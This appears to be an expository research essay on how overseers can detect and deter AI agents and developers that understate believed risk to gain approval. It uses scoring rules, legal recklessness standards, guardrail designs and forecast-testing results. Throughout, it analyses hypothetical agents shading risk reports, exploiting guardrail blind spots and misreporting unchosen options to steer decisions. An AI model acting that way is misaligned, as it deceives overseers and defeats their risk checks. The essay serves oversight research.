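# Verifying and incentivizing honest self-reported risk estimates from AI systems

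## Why a threshold on believed risk invites understatement

Many safety rules permit an action or a product release only if its risk falls below a set level. Some measure that risk by what the responsible party believes. When that party is an AI system or the company that built it, the rule works only if the party reports its belief honestly, but the rule also gives it a reason to understate the risk.

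Suppose an AI agent believes that an action it wants to take has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm. The rule lets it proceed only if it believes the chance is 1 in 10,000 or lower. Nobody else knows what the agent believes, so it can proceed by understating the chance as 1 in 10,000. Most likely no harm will follow, and nothing will ever contradict the statement.

The agent's *credence* is the probability it actually assigns to the harm, here 1 in 1,000. Its *reported risk* is the probability it states. The *reporter* is whoever states the risk, and *shading* is deliberately reporting a lower risk than one believes. The *approval stake* is what the reporter gains if its report leads to permission. The rule in the example is a *belief-relative threshold*, meaning that it permits an act if the actor's own credence in harm is below a set level.

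If approval is worth V to the agent, an honest report gains it nothing and an understated one gains it V. If there is no penalty for a false figure, the agent does better by understating whenever V is above zero, whatever its credence. An agent that puts the chance of harm at 1 in 10 can send the same 1 in 10,000, and a reader of the two reports could not tell the dangerous action from the borderline one.

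### Belief, evidence and objective chance

A rule-maker could apply the 1 in 10,000 threshold to objective chance or to the available evidence instead of to belief. Objective chance is how often actions of this type cause harm. A threshold on the available evidence would use the probability that a careful assessor would reach from the test results, logs and incident records.

The philosopher Derek Parfit drew the same distinctions for moral wrongness, and *not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, quotes and discusses his definitions. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong given all the relevant facts, in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong given what the evidence supports, and in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong given what the actor believes. The essay's example is a person who takes candy from a baby for fun,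 not knowing that the candy is poisoned. This saves the child's life, but it is wrong in the belief-relative sense because the person believes the candy is harmless. Suppose instead that someone sees a label marking the candy as poisonous to infants, fails to draw the conclusion, and kindly leaves the candy with the baby. That act is wrong in the evidence-relative sense but not in the belief-relative sense.

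The type of threshold determines what an inspector can check. Under a threshold on objective chance, the agent's statement is a claim that other people can test, for instance by running the action many times in a simulation. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the action breaks the rule whatever the agent believed. Under a threshold on evidence, a second assessor can redo the estimate from the same file. Neither check settles whether an agent has met a threshold on belief, because a simulation that yields 1 in 1,000 does not establish that the agent believed 1 in 1,000. The agent's statement is the only direct evidence of its belief, so the rule depends entirely on the agent's honesty.

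The difference is smaller when the reporter controls the evidence, such as when a company tests a model that only its own staff can use. But the company can still hand over its test results, whereas it can only state its credence.

Belief-relative thresholds have some advantages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objective risk usually means a frequency, and a new system taking a new kind of action has no track record from which to estimate one. An advanced agent may also know more about its own plan than any assessor could learn in the time available, and a rule that ignored the agent's credence would make no use of that knowledge.

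### The link to recklessness

Criminal law has long used a test of this form. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, a person who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" acts recklessly if doing so departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. A person acts negligently if they "should be aware" of such a risk but are not. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) applies both terms to AI agents and their developers. Someone who knowingly drives with bad brakes is reckless, while a developer that skips extensive testing before deployment risks being negligent. The agent in the example is aware of the risk and goes ahead anyway, which is the mental element of recklessness. If it had sincerely believed the chance was 1 in 100,000, it could at worst be negligent.

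In *Farmer v. Brennan*, a case about prison officials' duty to protect inmates from assault, the US Supreme Court (1994) made liability depend on actual awareness of the risk. The Court noted that civil law generally also treats people as reckless if they ignore a risk so obvious that they should know of it. It chose the stricter criminal-law standard, under which an official must know facts that point to a substantial risk and must also infer that the risk exists. An official who knew the facts but believed, even unsoundly, that the risk was insubstantial could escape liability. The full Eleventh Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, reaffirmed that a plaintiff must show the defendant actually knew that his own conduct created the risk.

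A party under such a standard is harder to fault if it never records a high credence. It can write down a low figure, or avoid forming a view by not running the test that might produce a bad number. The Supreme Court has ruled out part of the second option by saying that an official who strongly suspects a danger and refuses to confirm it does not escape liability. The Court's example is an official who knows that staff are giving flu shots with a single needle and will not listen to a subordinate about the risk of spreading disease. A jury may also infer knowledge from the fact that a risk was obvious. Both principles work best for dangers that are longstanding and well documented. A 1 in 1,000 chance that a new AI agent's action goes badly wrong is neither, so an outsider has little basis for inferring that anyone was aware of it.

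It is also hard to establish what a company believes. The Court remarked on the "considerable conceptual difficulty" of searching for the state of mind of a governmental entity, and a firm whose engineers hold different credences presents much the same problem. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), which proposes formal measures of what a company knows, addresses this by examining the company's procedures. Under its approach, deliberately avoiding a reliable source of information counts as wilful blindness, deploying a high-stakes AI system with no validation procedure can count as recklessness, and failing to build the checks that would have exposed a flaw counts as negligence. This makes the question easier to answer, but it shifts the test away from belief and towards evidence.

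### Shading, honest error and absent belief

Suppose an agent reports a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, and an investigator later establishes that the true chance was 1 in 1,000. The agent may have deliberately understated the risk, or it may have believed its figure and been wrong. It may also have had no settled belief about the risk, in which case the figure was just text that the prompt happened to produce. These cases look the same from outside but call for different remedies, since a penalty won't correct an honest mistake and better data won't stop deliberate understatement.

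In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguished inaccurate beliefs held in good faith from stated probabilities that do not reflect what governs a model's decisions. They asked language models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability captured everything the model had gathered about the patient, also seeing the decision would not help an observer predict the true diagnosis. It did help, so the stated probabilities left out some of what the models had gathered, though the gap was small for the strongest models.

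Such a gap does not prove shading, since Yamin and colleagues point out that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) could lead a model to state distorted probabilities without any deliberate choice. A model could also understate risk without producing a gap. If it divided every credence by ten before stating it, it would pass, because its figures would still carry all of its information, on the wrong scale. The method cannot distinguish this model from an honest one that gives more weight to avoiding harm, because it makes no assumptions about the model's preferences.

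Whether AI systems have degrees of belief is partly an empirical question. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number, treated as the model's degree of belief, could account for its answers to 16 differently worded questions about the same case. They used 500 cases each from kidney disease screening, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For highly capable models, a number inferred from some of the answers ranked the others correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Weaker models did much worse. The probabilities that models stated were fairly good measures of the inferred belief, especially in the most capable models.

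So a capable model probably does have a belief it could misreport, whereas a weak model's low figure may not reflect much of a belief. This evidence comes from tasks in which the model had no approval to gain, and from events far more common than 1 in 1,000. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's belief shifts as it reasons. An agent might start at 1 in 1,000 and reason its way down to 1 in 10,000, and a rule based on the model's belief would have to specify which point in the reasoning counts.

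### Detecting and deterring

A regulator detects shading by establishing that a report, or a series of reports, stated a lower risk than the reporter believed. It can deter shading without detecting most of it, as long as the reporter expects to do better by reporting honestly. If random investigations expose 1 shaded report in 20, a penalty of more than 20 times what the reporter stands to gain from approval makes shading a loss on average.

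An overseer can also detect a distorted report without deterring it. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, analysed an agent whose report earns it both a payment for accuracy and a chance of approval. Their agent reports the probability of success and inflates it, whereas the agent in the running example reports risk and understates it. They note that detecting the distortion changes only what the overseer thinks, unless another rule attaches a consequence to it. Detection is also hard, they explain, because an inflated report looks just like an honest report from an agent with better prospects.

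It is not obvious what the penalty would be for an AI system. Experimenters can pay people for accuracy because they assume people like money, but Yamin and colleagues consider any such assumption about language models' preferences hard to justify.

### The system and the developer as reporters

The reporter can be the AI system itself. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm before each action and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a set limit. Since the true probability is unknown, the guardrail uses many theories of the world, one of which is assumed to be correct, and weights each by how well it fits the data. The cautious versions take their estimate from a pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

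They tested the idea on a toy problem in which an agent picks among ten options and any reward above a cutoff sets off an explosion. When they counted only the few most probable theories as plausible, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of options with a 50% chance of exploding. When they counted many more, it blocked almost everything. The underestimates were honest errors, because nothing in the experiment rewarded low estimates. One open problem they list is how to stop an agent from learning which dangerous actions the estimator wrongly scores as safe and then proposing those actions.

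Two later papers develop the guardrail into a system called Scientist AI, which predicts but has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it guards, so that the agent cannot easily get around it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, aims to remove the predictor's stake in approval entirely by never rewarding it during training for what happens after someone uses its predictions. They define honesty as being calibrated and non-strategic, so an honest predictor can still make mistakes. They argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries, and they prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce one.

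The proof leaves out harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, and the paper says that the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows is not fully solved. The threshold also shifts from evidence-relative risk to believed risk, because the predictor's target is the probability that its data support, but the guardrail compares the limit with the predictor's own estimate. In the running example, the actor and the estimator are not even separate, since the agent reports the risk of an action that it wants to take.

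The reporter can also be a developer that rates the catastrophic risk of its own model. California's SB 53 requires developers to report confidentially each quarter on catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can check its reports. A low rating can benefit a developer even when permission to launch doesn't depend on it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that reporting be proportional to risk, with lighter duties for a model no riskier than one already assessed and in public use. This is a sensible way to limit costs, but it also means that a lower rating saves the developer work.

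### Why rare harms make this hard

Comparing stated probabilities with the number of incidents would soon expose understatement if the harm happened every week, but it provides little evidence when the risk is 1 in 1,000 per action. Suppose an agent correctly believes that each action carries this risk but reports 1 in 10,000. Over 1,000 actions, there is a 37% chance that no harm occurs. If the reported figure were true, the chance would be 90%. A record with no harm therefore favours the reported figure by a factor of only about two and a half.

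Payments that depend on the outcome, such as proper scoring rules, have the same problem, because nearly every outcome is "no harm" whichever figure the agent gave. It would take about 3,000 such actions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harm. A developer estimating the chance of a catastrophe is in a worse position, because it has only one model and no earlier catastrophes to count.

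## Scoring rules when the report also decides approval

A proper scoring rule rewards a reporter based on its stated probability and the outcome, and the expected reward is highest when the reporter states the probability it believes. Most of the theory assumes that the reporter cares only about this reward. A reporter that also gains from approval has a second incentive, which is to report a figure that makes approval more likely. When the risk is small, this second incentive can easily be the stronger one.

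### The Brier and log scores

The Brier score is the squared gap between the report and the outcome, where harm counts as 1 and no harm as 0. If the reported risk is r, the reporter loses (1 − r)² when harm occurs and r² when it does not. A reporter whose credence is p therefore expects to lose

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on r, so the reporter does best by setting r equal to p. Any other report worsens its expected score by (r − p)².

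The log score gives the reporter ln r if harm occurs and ln(1 − r) if it does not. Both are negative, and closer to zero is better. The expected score, p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), rises until r reaches p, then falls. Compared with reporting p, reporting r lowers the expected score by p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)). Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that developers already use this score, with its sign reversed, as the loss function for training large language models to predict text.

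These formulas give the following expected costs for some understated risks:

| Credence | Reported risk | Cost under Brier | Cost under log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in 10 | 3 in 10 | 0.01 | 0.023 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00000081 | 0.0014 |
| 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.000039 |

The agent in the running example loses less than a millionth of a point under the Brier score when it understates its risk by a factor of ten. A forecaster who reports 30% when they believe 40% loses about 12,000 times as much. The Brier score depends on the absolute gap between the two probabilities, and that gap is always small when both probabilities are small. The log score depends on their ratio, which helps a great deal, but it still penalizes understatement only when harm occurs.

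Approval is worth V to the agent, as before, and one point of score is worth W. If the overseer approves any report of 1 in 10,000 or lower, the agent gains by understating the risk whenever V exceeds W times the expected score loss in the table. To deter the agent in the running example, W would have to be more than 1.2 million times V under the Brier score, or about 710 times V under the log score. An agent with a credence of 2 in 10,000 is harder to deter, and one with a credence just above the threshold loses almost no score by understating the risk.

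### Charging for approval

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) models an expert who has something to gain from the decision that a forecast informs. In the paper's example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback if she rents it. Under an ordinary scoring rule, the forecaster has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

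Boutilier proposes paying a proper score minus whatever the decision is worth to the expert. The deduction cancels the expert's stake in the decision, leaving only the score. He proved that every payment rule that makes honesty the best strategy for such an expert has this form. In the running example, the overseer would deduct V whenever it approved the action. The agent wouldn't need to know the threshold beforehand, as long as it could verify the decision afterwards. An overseer could instead keep the threshold secret and deduct nothing, but Boutilier notes that this weakens the incentive to misreport without removing it.

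An expert who expects to lose from the arrangement may refuse to take part. To guarantee that the expert never does worse than under its favourite decision, the decision maker may have to pay as much as the largest difference in value to the expert between any two decisions. In an approval scheme, that could mean paying V to rejected applicants, which would attract applications from people with dangerous projects. A regulator can avoid this problem by refusing permission to anyone who does not report.

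The harder requirement is that the overseer must know V. Boutilier showed that if the overseer knows each stake to within some margin, that margin limits both how much the expert can gain by misreporting and how far the expert will misreport. These limits are useful for ordinary probabilities, but much less so for small ones. If approval is worth 0.01 W and the overseer deducts 10% too little, the agent gains 0.001 W from being approved. Under the Brier score, this is enough to make it worthwhile for an agent that puts the chance of harm at 3%, 300 times the threshold, to understate its risk. Under the log score, the same error would make understating worthwhile for agents with credences up to about 8 in 10,000. If the overseer deducts too much, safe agents have a reason to overstate their risk to avoid the deduction.

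### Setting a stricter bar

The overseer may also be unable to deduct anything, for example because earlier training has already fixed how the agent is rewarded. Lovén and Tarkoma analysed this case, with an overseer who takes the scoring rule as given and chooses only how the chance of approval depends on the report.

The overseer wants to approve all agents whose risk is acceptable and only those agents, so the chance of approval has to rise sharply when reported risk falls below some level. Agents whose risk is above that level then gain by reporting a lower risk. Lovén and Tarkoma proved that the overseer's best approval rule always leaves some agents better off misreporting. Without a charge for approval, the only rules that keep every agent honest give all agents the same chance of approval whatever they report, so those rules can't separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.

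They also proved that the overseer can often approve exactly the agents it wants to, even if some misreport their risk, by setting the reporting threshold below the risk it will accept. In their example, restated here in terms of risk, the overseer will accept a risk of failure of up to 60%, and approval is worth 0.09 W to the agent under the Brier score. The overseer approves only reports of 30% or lower. An agent whose risk is exactly 60% would lose 0.09 W in expected score by reporting 30%, which equals the value of approval. An agent at 50% would lose only 0.04 W, so it reports 30% and is approved. An agent at 70% would lose 0.16 W, so it reports honestly and is rejected.

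Lovén and Tarkoma call the 30% figure the *reserve*. To set it, the overseer needs to know the scoring rule, the risk it is willing to accept and the ratio of V to W, but not how common dangerous agents are. The overseer also doesn't need a sharp cut-off. In this example, the chance of approval could rise steadily from zero to 100% as the reported risk falls from 45% to 30%. A somewhat gentler slope would cause only a few errors.

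The reports are still false, though. Every agent whose true estimate is between 30% and 60% reports 30%, so the overseer can no longer tell these agents apart. This matters only if the number is used for more than the approval decision, for example if an insurer also prices a policy on it or a regulator adds up reports from several developers. Lovén and Tarkoma acknowledge the problem for uses of this kind.

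The reserve requires room below the threshold for a lie with a large enough scoring penalty, and a threshold of 1 in 10,000 leaves very little. Under the Brier score, an agent exactly at the threshold can lose at most 0.0001², or 0.00000001, by understating its risk, and it loses that much only by reporting zero. A reserve therefore exists only if the accuracy weight is at least 100 million times the approval stake. Under the log score, a reserve always exists, because the penalty for reporting zero is unlimited if harm occurs. The table applies Lovén and Tarkoma's formula to this threshold, a calculation that is not in their paper.

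| Approval stake as a share of the accuracy weight | Reserve under Brier | Reserve under log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 14,600 | 1 in 10,045 |
| 1 in 100 million | exactly zero | 1 in 10,140 |
| 1 in 100,000 | none | 1 in 16,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | none | 1 in 600 million |
| 1 in 100 | none | about 10⁻⁴⁸ |

The log score gives a bar that an overseer could use when the stake is 1 in 100,000, but not when it is 1 in 100. At the higher stake, an agent that sincerely believes its action meets the threshold would have to report a risk of about 10⁻⁴⁸ to get approval. Nobody could defend that number as an estimate, and it is too small to store in standard 32-bit floating-point format.

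The scoring rule still works, because an agent that reports 10⁻⁴⁸ loses about 110 W if harm occurs, which is about 11,000 times what approval is worth to it. The agent in the running example would expect to lose about 0.10 W by reporting this and gain only 0.01 W, so it would not seek approval. In effect, the agent would be using the report to accept a very large penalty if harm occurs, not to estimate the risk.

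The overseer also needs a good estimate of the ratio of V to W. If it believes the ratio is 1 in 100,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000, it will set the bar at 1 in 16,200. An agent with a credence of 6 in 10,000, six times the threshold, will then expect to gain by lowering its report to the bar. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that this ratio is a property of the agent's training, so the reserve is only as accurate as the overseer's estimate of what training produced.

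### Outcomes seen only for approved actions

So far the overseer has scored every report, including those from agents it turned down. In practice, nobody finds out whether a blocked action would have caused harm. A reporter can exploit this when the overseer is choosing between several actions.

Othman and Sandholm (2010) studied a decision maker who asks an expert for each action's chance of success and takes the action rated most likely to succeed. They proved that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats success and failure alike, gives the expert the right incentives. Suppose one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. Under the log score, an honest expert steers the decision maker to the better action and expects a score of −0.69. If the expert instead claims that the better action has only a 20% chance, the decision maker takes the worse one, which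 is easier to predict, and the expert's expected score rises to −0.56. The false claim doesn't lower the expert's score because the decision maker never tries the better action.

The same gap lets an AI agent misreport risk in a way that scoring cannot detect. Suppose the agent favours a plan with a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm over an alternative with a 1 in 2,000 chance, and the overseer approves whichever looks safer. The agent can report its favoured plan honestly and claim that the alternative has a 1 in 100 chance of harm. The overseer then approves the favoured plan and can score only the report on that plan, which is true.

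Chen and co-authors proposed in 2011 that the decision maker should take every action with at least some small probability, and divide each score by the probability of the action taken. An action taken only 1 time in 1,000 then has its score multiplied by 1,000, so lying about it no longer raises the expected score. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, objects that people often cannot commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and may not know the exact probabilities they are using. The scheme is also slow when harms are rare. If an overseer lets through 1 in 1,000 of the actions it would otherwise block, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm, it will see on average one harm per million such actions. The payments also vary widely. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, describes an insurance mechanism that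 passes this financial risk to a third party, but it doesn't help whoever is harmed by the randomly approved action.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) examines two remedies that do not require randomising. One builds on earlier work by Oesterheld and Conitzer and rewards the reporter according to how well things turn out for the decision maker, so the reporter wants the decision maker to choose well. The paper adds a proper score for the action taken, small enough that it never makes a worse action more attractive. This requires the decision maker to put a value on every outcome, including the harm, and to know the minimum difference in expected value between any two actions. It also leaves the reporter's stake in approval in place, so an agent that wants approval for its own reasons still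 has to weigh that against its share of the results.

Their other remedy removes the reporter's incentive to favour predictable actions. The expected Brier loss has two parts, (r − p)² for the error in the report and p(1 − p) for the unpredictability of the outcome, and a reporter can reduce the second part by steering the decision maker towards a more predictable action. If the decision maker observes several outcomes of the same kind of action, it can estimate the unpredictability and subtract it from the loss. Two observations are enough for an estimate that is right on average. But when the risk is 1 in 1,000, two observations almost always show no harm, and the reporter's loss is then r², which is smallest for a report of zero, so only the rare cases with harm give the reporter a reason to report the true risk.

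### Reports that change the outcome

A report can also change the risk it describes. If an agent warns of a high risk and the overseer adds precautions, harm becomes less likely. Oesterheld and colleagues call a prediction a *fixed point* if it matches what the reporter believes after accounting for the prediction's own effects. They treat fixed points as the standard of honesty in this setting, and show that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where another report has a higher expected score than the only fixed point. Under fairly mild assumptions, the report with the highest expected score is almost never a fixed point.

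The distortion can also favour high figures. Suppose an agent believes that the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it reports that figure, but that a report of 1 in 100 would trigger precautions that eliminate the risk. Its expected Brier loss is about 0.001 if it reports the true figure and 0.0001 if it exaggerates. The score would therefore reward false alarms, while the agent's stake in being approved would push it to report a lower figure. An overseer who saw only the final number could not tell how much each incentive had affected it.

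Oesterheld and colleagues simulated predictions with five possible outcomes and randomly generated links between reports and outcomes. The best-scoring report was, on average, a straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true distribution. For yes-or-no events, they proved that a suitable scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small if the report's influence on the outcome has a known limit. But any such rule must reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. They give the example of paying a human expert millions of dollars near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

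They suggest changing what the predictor optimises instead. A training process can hold the world's response fixed while it adjusts the prediction, then update the response and repeat. If this process converges, it reaches a fixed point, which is a prediction that remains accurate after people react to it. The predictor has not chosen that point to improve its score. Some situations have several fixed points. In their example of a newspaper's AI system that predicts a bank run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove accurate once readers had reacted to them, so an honest forecast can still do damage.

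Another approach is to ask what the risk would be under each possible response, such as with and without extra precautions. This removes the report's direct effect on the answer, but claims about the actions not taken again go untested. Hudson illustrates this with an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Extra care would cut a certain group's chance of dying from 90% to 20%. A predictor can score well by stating 90% without extra care and a higher figure with it. The unit then withholds the care, and the prediction for untreated patients is accurate.

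Hudson proposes asking two or more predictors and rewarding each with its own score minus the average score of the others. A predictor then gains nothing by steering the unit towards a predictable choice, because its rivals' scores rise equally. If one predictor lies in a way that would change the choice, another can increase its own reward by telling the truth. Hudson proved that predictors report honestly about the chosen action in every equilibrium, and that among symmetric rules only this kind of zero-sum reward achieves this.

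The earlier version of the paper, Hudson (2024), adds that competing predictors also make randomisation safer, since the decision maker can randomise only among actions it would be willing to take. In experiments in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained with the zero-sum payment kept getting more accurate about the actions as a whole, while models trained without it became less accurate. The proofs assume that all the predictors have the same information.

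This competition removes the incentive that comes from the score, but not one that comes from approval. If two copies of a model both gain when the overseer approves an action, both can understate its risk. A copy that reported honestly instead would outscore the other, but in the running example that advantage is worth only 0.0014 W under the log score, and the copy would lose V. Joint scoring works best with predictors that have no stake in the approval.

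### Risk-averse reporters

A proper scoring rule makes honesty optimal for a reporter that maximises its expected payment. But people, and perhaps companies, also dislike variation in what they receive. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012) proved in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* that risk-averse reporters move their reported probabilities on yes-or-no questions towards 50%, because this narrows the gap between the two possible payments. More risk-averse reporters move further.

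A risk-averse reporter overstates the risk of a rare harm. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller give an exact formula for the log score when the reporter has constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that its dislike of a given gamble does not depend on its wealth. The stated risk depends on the reporter's credence and on its degree of risk aversion multiplied by the size of the payments. If this product is 1, a reporter with a credence of 1 in 1,000 states about 3%. Even if the product is 0.1, a reporter with a credence of 1 in 10,000 states about 1 in 4,300, so it fails a test it should pass if the approval threshold lies between those two figures.

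An overseer might welcome some exaggeration to offset shading, but it has no reason to expect the two to cancel out. In this model, smaller payments reduce the exaggeration, but deterring shading requires payments that are large compared with the approval stake.

Two other remedies also have drawbacks. The overseer can adjust the payments to undo the reporter's risk aversion, but it must then know exactly how risk-averse the reporter is. Alternatively, it can pay in lottery tickets for a fixed prize. A reporter that maximises expected utility should then care only about its chance of winning, although Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller describe the experimental evidence for this method as mixed. Lottery tickets also cannot impose the unlimited losses of the log score, so the overseer would have to restrict the reports it accepts. One experiment they discuss accepted only probabilities between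 0.1 and 0.9 to limit losses under the log score, but a restriction like that would exclude every report that matters here.

### Reporters that cannot pay

Nearly all of these schemes need a large penalty when harm occurs. To see why, suppose the overseer ignores the agent's report and charges a fixed fine whenever an approved action causes harm. The agent gains V from going ahead and expects to lose the fine times its credence in harm. If the fine is 10,000 times V, the agent goes ahead only if its credence is below 1 in 10,000, as the threshold requires. If approval is worth 10% more to the agent than the overseer thought, the cut-off rises only to 1.1 in 10,000, whereas a similar mistake in Boutilier's deduction let through agents with a credence of 3%.

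But the fine works only if the reporter can pay it. If the reporter can lose at most 100 times V, the strictest threshold the fine can enforce is 1 in 100. A developer cannot pay more than it owns, so it cannot pay the full fine for any launch that earns more than a ten-thousandth of the company's value. Lovén and Tarkoma note that an AI agent may have no budget, in which case the overseer cannot charge it for approval either.

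If the penalty can't be increased, the overseer can try to reduce the agent's stake in approval. Lovén and Tarkoma suggest training models to care more about accuracy and less about getting permission, which is an option for AI systems but not for companies. An overseer can also approve at random. When no reserve exists, it can give agents that report zero risk a small chance of approval, set so that an agent exactly at the threshold expects to gain as much from that chance as it loses in score by lying. This sorts agents correctly, but with the Brier score, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 and a stake of 0.01 W, the chance of approval is one in a million, so the scheme would block almost every safe action along with the dangerous ones.

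An agent without money can still lose future approvals. Lovén and Tarkoma expect that a credible threat to revoke an agent's autonomy would partly restore honesty, but they leave the analysis of repeated dealings to later work. Judging roughly from the figures for the simple fine, if the overseer revokes permission only after a harm, the agent must expect at least 10,000 further approvals of equal value for the loss to match the fine. An agent that requests permission hundreds of times a day could expect that many, unlike a developer that releases a few models a year.

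## What a short record of outcomes can reveal

An overseer that cannot charge the agent can still record the outcome of each approved action and compare the outcomes with the risks the agent reported. How long that record must be depends partly on how often the overseer is willing to reject an honest agent by mistake.

### How many actions expose a tenfold understatement

Suppose the agent reports a 1 in 10,000 risk of harm for every action when the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The overseer plans to reject the reported figure after a single harm, but wants at most a 5% chance of rejecting a correct figure. Even an agent with a correct figure causes a harm sooner or later, so the overseer can apply this rule to only about 510 actions. Over that many actions, this agent has a 60% chance of causing no harm, so the rule catches the understatement only 40% of the time.

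Waiting for more harms allows a longer record. The table uses a false alarm rate of 5% and assumes that every action carries the same risk, independently of the others.

| Harms needed to reject | Actions covered | Chance of catching a true risk of 1 in 1,000 | Chance of catching a true risk of 2 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 510 | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | about 3,550 | 87% | 16% |
| 3 | about 8,180 | 99% | 23% |
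| 15 | about 92,000 | nearly 100% | 82% |

An agent that acts 300 times a day takes about 3,550 actions in 12 days, so the two-harm rule is practical for a busy agent. But the rule catches an agent only after two serious harms, and usually misses an agent that understates its risk by a factor of two. Bank supervisors use a similar count to backtest banks' forecasts of trading losses, where a new outcome arrives every trading day.

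The overseer could also update its odds after every action. Each harm multiplies the odds that the risk per action is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10,000 by ten, and about 2,560 harmless actions cancel that increase.

Neither method can distinguish shading from an honest mistake, but the agent's later reports can help. An honest agent should raise its risk estimate after the harms occur, so an agent that keeps reporting 1 in 10,000 is either shading or a poor forecaster.

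A developer's estimate for one model is much harder to test. Suppose the developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and the truth is 10%. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 95% at the developer's figure and 59% at the true one, so five such years would favour the false figure by about 1.6 to 1. A catastrophe in any year would favour the true figure by 10 to 1, but waiting for one is not an acceptable way to test the estimate.

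### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

The table assumes a constant risk. If the overseer assumes nothing about how outcomes arise, a forecaster who knows nothing can pass most tests, however long the record. The best-known example is the calibration test, which checks whether events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other stated probability. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game in which Nature picks the sequence of outcomes and the forecaster picks a method. Nature can defeat any method that doesn't randomise, but a forecaster who randomises can become calibrated on any sequence without knowing anything about it.

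*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) extended this result to any test that does not reject true probabilities. The proof uses the minimax theorem from game theory. A forecaster who knew the process generating the outcomes could pass by reporting the true probabilities. The theorem then implies that a single random strategy does well against every sequence of outcomes, even without that knowledge.

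*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a simple case in which the tester only compares the average forecast with how often the event happened. The forecaster keeps a running total of forecasts minus outcomes. It forecasts 100% when the total is below zero, 0% when the total is above zero, and 50% when the total is zero. This keeps the total close to zero, so after enough outcomes the averages match.

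They proved that such a strategy exists for every test that is unlikely to reject the true probabilities, whatever they are, and that uses only the outcomes and forecasts so far. The forecaster must know the test in advance. Shmaya (2008) extended the result to a wider class of tests of period-by-period forecasts.

Later work restored useful tests by giving up one of these conditions. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) requires the forecaster to hand over a complete theory before any data arrive. A complete theory is a rule that gives a probability after every possible history. This requirement is easier to meet for an AI system than for a human expert, because a frozen copy of a model can serve as the rule and an overseer can query it about histories that never happened. The guarantee is weak because, although every random strategy fails on some sequences, for any finite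 list of ways the data might arise, an ignorant forecaster can still make failure very unlikely under all of them.

Another option is to restrict which processes the tester considers possible. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) shows why, using a test that passes the forecaster if the actual outcomes were more likely under the forecast than under a fixed benchmark. With no restriction, an ignorant forecaster can pick one possible sequence at random, declare it impossible, and spread its probability over the others. Every other sequence is then more likely under the forecast than under the benchmark. With ten yes-or-no outcomes, the forecaster fails at most 1 time in 1,024.

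Pomatto proved that a useful test exists for a set of candidate processes if and only if an observer who is unsure which one is correct, and averages over them, would make predictions unlike those of any single candidate. The constant risk in the table meets this condition. An observer who doesn't know the risk raises their estimate after each harm, whereas under any one constant risk the probability stays the same. When the condition holds, the best tests compare the forecaster with such an observer. But Olszewski and Sandroni point out in their 2008 paper that if outcomes are independent and have a constant probability, a tester with enough data could work out that probability without a forecaster.

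*A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) makes a weaker assumption, that the order of the cases carries no information, and this helps less. An ignorant expert can still pass a test that uses a limited record, although a test without that limit can reject such experts.

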